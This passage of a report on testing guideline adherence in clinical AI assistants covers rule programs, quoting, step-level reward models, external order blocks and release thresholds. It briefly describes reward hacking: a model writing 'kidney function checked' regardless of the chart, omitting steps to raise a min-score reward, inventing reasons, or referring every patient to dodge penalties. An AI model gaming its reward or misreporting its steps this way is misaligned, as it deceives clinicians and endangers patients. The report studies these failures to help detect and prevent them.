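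Accuracy on the lung cancer guideline was only 54.8%. All the worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guideline, so the lung cancer result is a better indication of how the method would do on a new document. Writing the rules in a single stage did about as well on the lung cancer guideline, at 58.2%.

The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient vignettes. Precision was 89.4% and recall 76.6%, so the system missed nearly a quarter of the recommendations that applied. Seven of the 18 misses came from a single recommendation, which applied to seven patients and appeared for none of them. An error like this affects every such patient until someone fixes it, but it is easier to find than a random slip. The researchers attribute most of the errors to facts that the model missed or added when it read the vignettes, not to the rules.

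Missing data is particularly dangerous because this kind of logic program treats anything absent from its input as false. Suppose a rule orders potassium unless the patient has low kidney function. If nobody has measured the patient's kidney function, the program finds no record of low function and orders the potassium. A safer rule requires a recorded kidney function of 20 mL/min or higher.

Some guideline text can't be converted into a program. For example, "Every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning" contains no condition that a patient could meet. *MedGuideX* started with 3,796 recommendations and ended with 2,793 working programs. Nearly all the losses came when a language model checked the decision trees for completeness, clear conditions and support in the guideline. The conversion and the checks have to be repeated for each new edition of a guideline.

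Lu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether executable rules improve the steps as well as the decision. They tested two small models on Chen and colleagues' cases, first with the guideline in the input and then with a program that applied the rules.

| Model | Decision agreement | Similarity to reference path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with rules | 96.3% | 80.7% |
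| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 74.3% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with rules | 92.2% | 79.1% |

Decisions improved by 13 and 18 points but paths by only 3 and 7, so a team that measured only decisions would greatly overestimate the effect on the steps. The gap may arise because the model still writes the final answer and can leave out steps the program carried out. If so, a hospital could show the program's own log. The decision scores are also inflated, because the researchers built the rules from the same trees that supplied the answer key.

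A test on lung cancer records compared rules and prompting more directly. Given the same patient facts and cancer stage, the rule-based program chose the treatment scenario that matched the clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases. The model with the best prompt, which included the rules word for word, did so in 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not improve the result (58.3%), and adding worked examples lowered it to 35.4%. Larger models might do better, since the study tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

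The program still depends on what the model gives it. For example, it can't apply a limit of 20 mL/min if the model writes that a patient's kidneys are "somewhat impaired". The same rules matched the clinician's scenario 67.0% of the time when they used facts the model had extracted into fixed fields, but 24.7% of the time when they used a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage.

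Running the rules takes little time or computation. On Chen and colleagues' cases, the system made an average of 2.3 model calls and took 15 seconds per case, compared with 20.5 calls and 211 seconds for a system in which several models discuss the case. Most of the work is in writing and checking the rules. For this system, AI coding assistants drafted the rules and the researchers reviewed them, but no independent clinicians checked them.

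### Quoting instead of rewriting

A model that paraphrases a protocol can drop a condition or change a dose. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having a program copy the answer word for word from the guideline. The model first picks the relevant guideline, then receives its text with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question.

Three clinicians, all study authors, reviewed answers to 96 questions about a London hospital's guidelines for acute care. They compared this method with one that asked the model for the fewest sentences that answered the question and included anything critical to safety.

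| Clinicians' rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

Asking for a short answer apparently led the model to omit important content, even though the instructions told it to keep anything critical to safety. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of line numbers, because the prompt that used them also told the model to include a line whenever it was unsure. That prompt's answers were also more than twice as long, averaging 109 words against 45. Only 12 questions had ratings from all three clinicians, who agreed fully on completeness for six of them.

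The advantage shrinks with longer documents. On national guidelines averaging more than 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini's line-number answers averaged 441 words, too many for a nurse to read before each order. When the model instead drafted an answer from memory and then found supporting sentences, it recovered more of the medical terms in the reference answers, in fewer words.

Quoting works well when a nurse asks what the potassium protocol says. The answer would probably include the line about kidney function, but the nurse would still have to compare the limit with the patient's result. The study tested answers to questions, not whether anyone followed the steps for a patient. The method also quotes a protocol exactly even if it is outdated. The study left out flowcharts and tables, and one answer about when a patient with a kidney stone could go home omitted the criterion on the stone's size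 and position, which required looking at a table. A potassium dose table could pose the same problem.

### Rewarding correct steps in training

Developers can also try to change the model itself. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. To create the training data, a large language model reads a medical question, the correct answer, passages retrieved from guidelines and other medical literature, and an example of step-by-step reasoning. It marks each step right or wrong. The researchers then train a smaller model, the reward model, to predict these marks. The reward model can pick the best of many answers or select examples for further training.

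The labeled data cost less than $20 to make. Using the scores takes a lot of computation, because the system generates 64 answers to each question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.8% alone and 78.2% when the reward model helped choose the answer. But a majority vote among the same 64 answers reached 74.9%, so the reward model added only about 3 points beyond voting.

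All seven main benchmarks measure the accuracy of the final answer. The only direct evidence on steps is a comparison with medical experts on 180 labels from six questions. The correlation with the experts was 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. On the hard questions, this was much better than older ways of labeling steps.

Even accurate labels would not solve the problem of omissions, because the reward model scores only steps that appear. Yun and colleagues set the score of the whole reasoning to that of its weakest step:

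Score = min(r₁, r₂, …, r_K)

Each r is the score of one step, from 0 to 1, and the total is the lowest of these scores. Suppose the four steps of the potassium protocol score 0.95, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, with 0.70 for the kidney check. The total is 0.70. If the model leaves out the kidney check and the other scores stay the same, the total rises to 0.90. Leaving out a step can never lower the total, so training on this reward could encourage the omissions it was supposed to prevent. Developers could avoid this by scoring every step in the reference path and giving a missing step zero, but then each training case needs a reference path.

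*FaithMed* (2026) rewards broader habits, using a grader model to score whether the reasoning states a clear clinical question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the conclusion. A model that never searches for evidence would lose credit, but the criteria don't list the steps of any particular protocol.

Rewarding written reasoning can also teach the model to appear to follow guidelines without doing so. For example, it may write "kidney function checked" in every reply, regardless of what is in the chart, because the phrase is rewarded. Evaluators can test for this with pairs of patients who differ only in the kidney result. Training on final answers can't replace rewards for reasoning, since in Bhatt and Zitnik's study it raised accuracy far more than guideline adherence.

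Reward models are also hard to audit. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes existing ones for giving a score with little or no explanation, and for often relying on a fixed set of retrieved documents. When a guideline changes, developers can give a reward model like Med-PRM the new text, but a model already trained on the old edition may keep following that edition.

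### Blocking an order until the checks pass

The repairs so far make a correct path more likely, but none of them stops a dangerous order. A program placed between the model and the hospital's systems can. For the potassium protocol, it would accept an order only if:

- the latest potassium result is at least 3.0 and below 4.0 mEq/L
- the record contains a recent kidney result of 20 mL/min or higher
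- the dose matches the potassium level

If any condition fails, the program rejects the order and gives the reason. The hospital has to define "recent" because the protocol does not. Ghafouri's rule-based checker looked for skipped laboratory checks after the fact, and similar rules could run before an order goes through.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a language model write such rules from a policy for agents that use health records. For example, the policy requires the agent to review allergies before ordering medication and to get confirmation before changing a record. A program outside the model applies the rules, so no argument or hidden instruction in the model's input can prevent it from applying them. If the program fails, it blocks the action.

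The researchers replayed recorded runs from MedAgentBench, the simulated health record that Ghafouri also used. The rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs in which an agent tried to change the record, which shows that the rules are strict but doesn't show that they are right. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation. The allergy rule fired three times. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, and the replay can't show whether the agents would have met the requirements after a first refusal. Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such controls, did not test whether agents could still complete their tasks. They warn that developers may switch off protections that interfere too much.

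The study didn't test the order of steps either. The rule language evaluates each request separately, with no record of earlier actions, and the researchers leave rules about sequence to future work. A simple workaround for the kidney check is for the surrounding software to attach the latest kidney result and its date to every potassium order, so that the rule needs no other information.

A block can't add a step that the model omits. It can reject a potassium order without a kidney result, but it can't act if the model never orders the repeat test. The hospital could require both orders in one request, or have a program look for missing companion orders. *GRASP* (2026) describes a written procedure of this kind for an AI agent. The agent finds each active opioid order, looks for a matching prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and adds one if it is missing. The procedure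 also warns against common mistakes, such as counting completed orders as active. Because the procedure is an instruction to the model, the model may still fail to follow it.

A block on the model's orders also can't stop bad advice. If the model tells a nurse to give 60 mEq and the nurse enters the order, the program has to check the nurse's order too. Putting the rules in the ordering system, where they apply to everyone, would cover orders from both the model and the nurse.

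### How much to leave to the model

These repairs work together. In the potassium protocol, software can read the potassium and kidney results directly from the record, apply the limits, choose the dose and add the repeat test. Using a language model for these steps only adds ways to fail. A model may be useful for answering questions about the protocol with quotations, and for finding out from the nursing notes whether the patient can swallow. If the notes don't make that clear, the system should ask the nurse.

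Other guidelines leave more of the interpretation to the model. A headache guideline depends on how patients describe their pain, and a program can't apply a rule about "sudden" headaches until someone has decided whether the patient's headache was sudden. The evaluator can ask the model that question separately and test the model on notes where clinicians have already agreed on the answer.

After any repair, the evaluator should rerun the original test on new cases and report errors in both directions, including routine potassium withheld from patients who need it.

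## When departing from a guideline is right, and how to set a pass mark

Clinicians sometimes give better care by departing from a guideline, so a test that counts every departure as an error will penalize some good care. A hospital needs a way to tell justified departures from mistakes. Before it releases a system, it also has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it can accept.

### The case against aiming for full adherence

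Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. *Clinical practice guidelines and quality of care for older patients with multiple comorbid diseases* (Boyd et al., 2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions and found that she would take 12 medications. Some of these drugs could interact with each other or worsen her other diseases, yet a model that recommended all 12 would adhere perfectly to every guideline.

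Guidelines also disagree and go out of date. For the low-risk woman with diabetes described earlier, a model cannot follow both the US and the British guidance on statins. A doctor who acted on the new evidence on blood pressure a year before the 2025 update would have lost marks for departing from the guideline.

Full adherence to a conditional recommendation can be a sign of poor care. Suppose 30% of informed patients would decline a treatment that a panel conditionally recommends. A model that orders it for everyone scores 100% for adherence but gives 30% of patients something they don't want. The same problem arises with any patient who values comfort over a longer life or won't take a drug because of its side effects.

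Resources are also limited. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* points out that physicians spread tests over several visits and hold back those that are unlikely to help, whereas a language model can list every test in the textbook without facing those limits. The study cites evidence that models recommend more tests and referrals than treating physicians do, at a higher projected cost. A score based on recall alone would reward these extra recommendations.

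If these points are right, the target for adherence should be below 100%, because a system that follows the guideline for every patient is almost certainly ignoring something important about a few of them.

### Why a silent omission is different

Some departures from a guideline are right, but that doesn't make it acceptable for a model to leave out a kidney check without comment. A clinician who departs for a good reason knows what the guideline recommends and why it doesn't suit the patient. Colleagues can examine the reason and disagree with it. If many clinicians depart from the same recommendation for the same reason, the hospital has grounds to change its protocol.

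If a model skips a step without explanation, nobody can tell whether it rejected the step or never considered it. Giving the model the benefit of the doubt would make the score useless, because someone could defend almost any omission after the fact.

Clinicians don't write down a reason each time they skip a minor step, so requiring models to do so arguably holds them to a higher standard than people. This is a good reason to limit the requirement. A model that offers an alternative to a conditional recommendation should need only a few words about the patient's preference, or none if the guideline lists both options. For strong recommendations and safety checks, a sentence of explanation is easy for the model to provide and gives the clinician a chance to object.

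The model's freedom to depart from a document should also depend on how binding the document is. Protocols are more binding than guidelines, so a model that helps nurses follow a protocol shouldn't depart from it on its own authority. It should describe the problem and refer the decision to the physician.

### How to score a justified departure

Evaluators could put each required step of the reference path into one of four groups:

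- *Followed:* the model takes the step.
- *Justified departure:* the model states the recommendation, gives a reason that the chart supports, and says what it proposes instead. Two clinicians, working separately, accept the reason.
- *Unjustified departure:* the model gives a reason, but the chart doesn't support it or the clinicians reject it.
- *Silent omission:* the model neither takes the step nor mentions it.

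The evaluator reports four counts instead of one score. Justified departures are counted separately from errors and adherence, so readers can see how often the model departs from the guideline.

To try this out, suppose the 58-year-old woman with a potassium of 3.1 and a kidney function of 65 started spironolactone this morning. Spironolactone is a drug that raises potassium, and the constructed protocol doesn't mention it. One model replies:

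> Potassium is 3.1 mEq/L and kidney function is 65 mL/min. The protocol calls for 60 mEq by mouth. She started spironolactone today, which raises potassium, so ask the physician to confirm the dose before ordering it. Order a repeat test for tomorrow morning.

A second model orders 60 mEq and a repeat test without mentioning her kidneys. Both replies contain three of the four steps, so both have a step recall of 3/4.

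| Reply | Followed | Justified departure | Unjustified departure | Silent omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the dose to the physician because of spironolactone | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orders the dose without a kidney check | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the spironolactone reason, but she isn't taking the drug | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The four counts separate replies that would get the same score on recall. The third row matters because models invent reasons, as PaLM 2 did in the heart valve study, so evaluators have to check each reason against the patient's chart.

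Clinicians may disagree about the first reply in this example, since one new tablet of spironolactone probably won't raise her potassium much by tomorrow, and some physicians would give the 60 mEq. When reviewers disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement instead of forcing a verdict. A model could also avoid silent omissions by referring every patient to the physician. To catch this, the evaluator can run the same case without spironolactone, where the model should order the dose. If it still refers her, the drug was not why it departed from the guideline in the original case.

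### What physicians did with AI advice

The Google study that varied the guideline text also tested doctors. Nine primary care physicians, with a median of 11 years' experience after training, wrote plans for 200 invented patients, one physician per patient. They could use ordinary references but no AI. They then saw advice from Gemini 3 Flash, which had searched the web and combined four drafts, and could revise their plans. A grader model rated 50.5% of the plans adherent before the advice and 70.0% after.

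| Type of case | Cases | Adherent alone | Adherent after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care clinic | 95 | 61% | 74% |
| Emergency or general hospital care | 52 | 52% | 73% |
| Specialist care | 53 | 30% | 60% |
| All | 200 | 50.5% | 70.0% |

The 50.5% is weak evidence of how well these doctors treat their own patients, because more than half the cases belonged in a hospital or with a specialist. On the clinic cases, the gain was about 13 points instead of 19.5. Physicians also write short notes and leave out routine steps, so some of their apparent omissions were probably things they would have done. The AI advice may have prompted them to write more down without changing what they would do.

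The study's design also makes the gain itself uncertain. No group of physicians revised their plans without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. Only one doctor handled each case, so the results also depend on nine people's writing habits and openness to suggestions.

The grader is another problem, because it passed 13 of the 42 AI-written plans that physicians judged less than adherent. The published agreement of 89% is also probably too high, because the physicians saw an earlier grader rating before giving their own, and the researchers tuned the grader on the same 200 cases. They did not check it against human ratings of physician-written plans, which are the plans in the experiment. Extra wording rarely changed the grader's verdict, which stayed the same for 96% of plans when the researchers more than doubled the length without adding actions. But the grader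 can still reward a plan that lists more actions.

Within those limits, the advice seems to have helped much more often than it hurt. Ratings rose for 51 plans and fell for six. After seeing the advice, physicians added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of cases and dropped a required diagnostic test in 3.5%.

In one case, a physician departed from the AI's advice and gave a reason. A 45-year-old woman had signs of an underactive thyroid, and the AI recommended starting levothyroxine, a replacement hormone that patients often take for life, before any blood test had confirmed the diagnosis. The physician added a missing blood test from the AI's list but rejected the drug, writing, "I would only start levothyroxine if the levels are low." The reference answer matched this decision. Because the physician wrote down the reason, a reviewer can judge the decision quickly.

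### A four-level severity scale

The study's grader places each plan on one of four levels instead of marking it only as adherent or not. It starts with the most serious level and moves down until one fits. The last column applies the scale to the constructed potassium protocol.

| Level | Meaning in the study | Potassium example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Adherent or acceptable | Matches the recommendation or an equivalent choice | Both checks, the right dose and a repeat test |
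| 3. Minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe | No repeat test |
| 2. Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm | No potassium for a patient who needs it |
| 1. Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign | 60 mEq for a patient whose kidneys are failing |

This is more useful than a single adherence rate, since a hospital will care far more about level 1 than level 3. Between 0.18% and 0.87% of plans had a major deviation, depending on the model and type of guideline text. These rates are low, but even 0.5% would mean 50 major deviations in 10,000 plans. There is also little evidence that the grader can recognize major deviations, because only one of the 200 plans that physicians rated had one.

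The scale works poorly for safety checks. The grader's instructions class a missing baseline safety screen as a minor deviation, so omitting the kidney check for the woman with healthy kidneys would probably count as minor. The same omission becomes a major deviation when the next patient's kidney function is 14. The hospital should count missing critical checks separately, whatever level the plan receives.

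### Whether better adherence improves health

Guidelines can improve care when people introduce them well. Grimshaw and Russell's *Effect of clinical guidelines on medical practice* (1993) reviewed 59 rigorous evaluations, and all but four found significant improvements in how clinicians worked. Only 11 measured patients' outcomes, and nine of those found an improvement. The effects varied considerably in size, and studies with good results may have been more likely to be published. Many trials of decision tools still measure what clinicians do. For example, Wynberg, Mishra and colleagues' *Impact of an electronic clinical decision support algorithm (eCDSA) on antibiotic prescribing* evaluated a tool in Cambodian health centers by its effect on antibiotic prescriptions for patients with fever.

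*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct evidence for language models, from a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and offer advice, and it was instructed to follow Kenya's national guidelines. Officers could ignore the advice.

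An expert panel reviewed records from 2,000 visits. The odds that the panel judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34), and the results for diagnoses and notes were similar. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor. Its interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

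The result doesn't rule out that better plans improve health. Failures were rarer than the researchers expected, so the trial had little power to detect a modest effect. Its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer says she would have missed an infant's heart murmur without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, but a child sent home with the murmur undetected might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

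It is less clear that the tool improved adherence. The panel judged plans from the written record, so better notes may have made the care look better. When the researchers measured specific practices, officers with the tool were not clearly more likely to use antibiotics correctly, start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure or refer malnourished children to a nutritionist, though some of these groups were small. An earlier study of a nearly identical tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

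The trial also provides rare evidence on departures. The panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision to follow or depart justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases, so at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures (65%) were unjustified. These were departures from a model's advice rather than from a guideline, and only in cases with an alert, but they are a reason not to assume that clinicians who depart usually know better.

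A hospital can reasonably treat adherence as a safeguard that is plausibly linked to patients' health. It also doesn't need to wait for a trial to consider it dangerous to give potassium without first checking kidney function. But it shouldn't claim that a 10-point rise in an adherence score will make patients healthier unless it has measured their health too.

### What US and EU rules require

Regulators might be expected to ask for evidence that software follows the protocol it claims to apply. The current FDA guidance on decision support, dated January 29, 2026, does not. It is nonbinding, and it interprets the exemption from device regulation mentioned earlier. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

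1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a continuous glucose reading.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation.

Software for patients remains a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because a clinician in a hurry can't properly review the basis for its recommendations. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as "time critical". The potassium assistant could plausibly qualify for the exemption if a nurse reviews its drafts. One of the FDA's examples of exempt software reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. An assistant that placed potassium orders by itself would be much harder to fit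 within the third criterion.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the guideline with its date or version, showing how the patient's data match its criteria, flagging missing data, and describing in plain language how they validated the software. A potassium assistant that did all this would display the kidney result, or the lack of one, next to the dose, which would make many skipped checks visible. But the guidance doesn't set a test of whether the software takes every required step in order, or a maximum rate of omissions.

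In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support a device's intended purpose with clinical evidence. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Many of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, including for AI in medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products, and says the delay is partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need.

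Neither EU law prescribes a test of protocol compliance, so for now the hospital has to set its own pass mark. A manufacturer that says its product applies a particular protocol would presumably need evidence for that claim, and some of it could come from the logs.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a hospital wants to release an assistant that drafts orders under the constructed potassium protocol, with nurses reviewing each draft. Before testing, the hospital sets three kinds of threshold, and the assistant has to meet all of them. The numbers here are invented.

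For critical omissions, the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it gets through 300 cases without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A system that bad would pass less than one time in 20, so a result with no failures puts an upper bound of about 1% on the rate. By the same calculation, an upper bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases.

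A strict rule will also reject some good systems. A system that skips the check only once in 1,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The hospital can reduce this risk by testing more cases and allowing a failure or two.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed to bound the rate at 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

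It has to choose a row in advance. If it starts with 299 cases, finds a failure and then extends the test to 473, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The cases must be separate patients for whom the step is due. Running 10 vignettes 30 times each doesn't give 300 independent cases, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A random sample would include few patients with failing kidneys, so the hospital also builds a second set of 300 patients who all have the condition. Any order for potassium in this second set counts as a failure.

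The grader must also be able to detect failures. Finding no missing checks in 300 cases puts an upper bound of about 1.2% on their rate if the grader detects 85% of them, and about 2.7% if it detects 37%. Here a program checks the log for a kidney result before every order, and clinicians read all the replies.

For overall adherence, the hospital wants to be 95% confident that at least 90% of replies either follow the protocol or depart from it for a reason the reviewers accept. It reports these two kinds of reply separately. It chose 90% because an audit found that its nurses follow the protocol for about 90% of patients. The 50.5% in the physician experiment would be a poor basis for a threshold because it comes from different work. For factual accuracy, at least 95% of replies must contain no false statement.

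The assistant fails the first test. The hospital changes the software so that every potassium order must include the latest kidney result, then tests the assistant again on new patients.

| Measure | Threshold | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney check missing before a dose | Below 1% | 2 of 300; could be 2.1% | 0 of 300; could be 1.0% |
| Potassium ordered despite failing kidneys | Below 1% | 0 of 300; could be 1.0% | 0 of 300; could be 1.0% |
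| Protocol followed or departure justified | At least 90% | 285 of 300; could be 92.4% | 282 of 300; could be 91.2% |
| No false statement | At least 95% | 297 of 300; could be 97.4% | 298 of 300; could be 97.9% |

The "could be" figures are the least favorable rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence. Zero misses in 300 cases gives 0.99%, just below the 1% limit. In the first test, the assistant missed the kidney check in 0.67% of cases, but the true rate could be as high as 2.1%, which is above the limit. The hospital is therefore right not to release it, even though it did well on everything else. Adherence fell slightly in the second test because the assistant withheld routine potassium from a few patients with no recent kidney result.

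The hospital should limit the number of attempts. A system with a true omission rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the first threshold each time, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

The hospital also has to decide whether 1% is low enough. If the assistant drafts 5,000 potassium orders a year, a 1% rate means 50 missed checks. If 5% of patients have failing kidneys, two or three of those missed checks would involve a patient the potassium could seriously harm. That may be acceptable if a nurse reviews each draft and the ordering system blocks any order without a kidney result. If the assistant could place orders itself with no such block, the hospital should require the 0.1% bound and test 2,995 cases.

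Based on these results, the hospital releases the assistant for drafts only and keeps running the program that checks the log on every order. The approval covers this model, this search index and this edition of the protocol. If the hospital changes the kidney limit from 20 to 30 mL/min, it has to rewrite the affected cases and test again.
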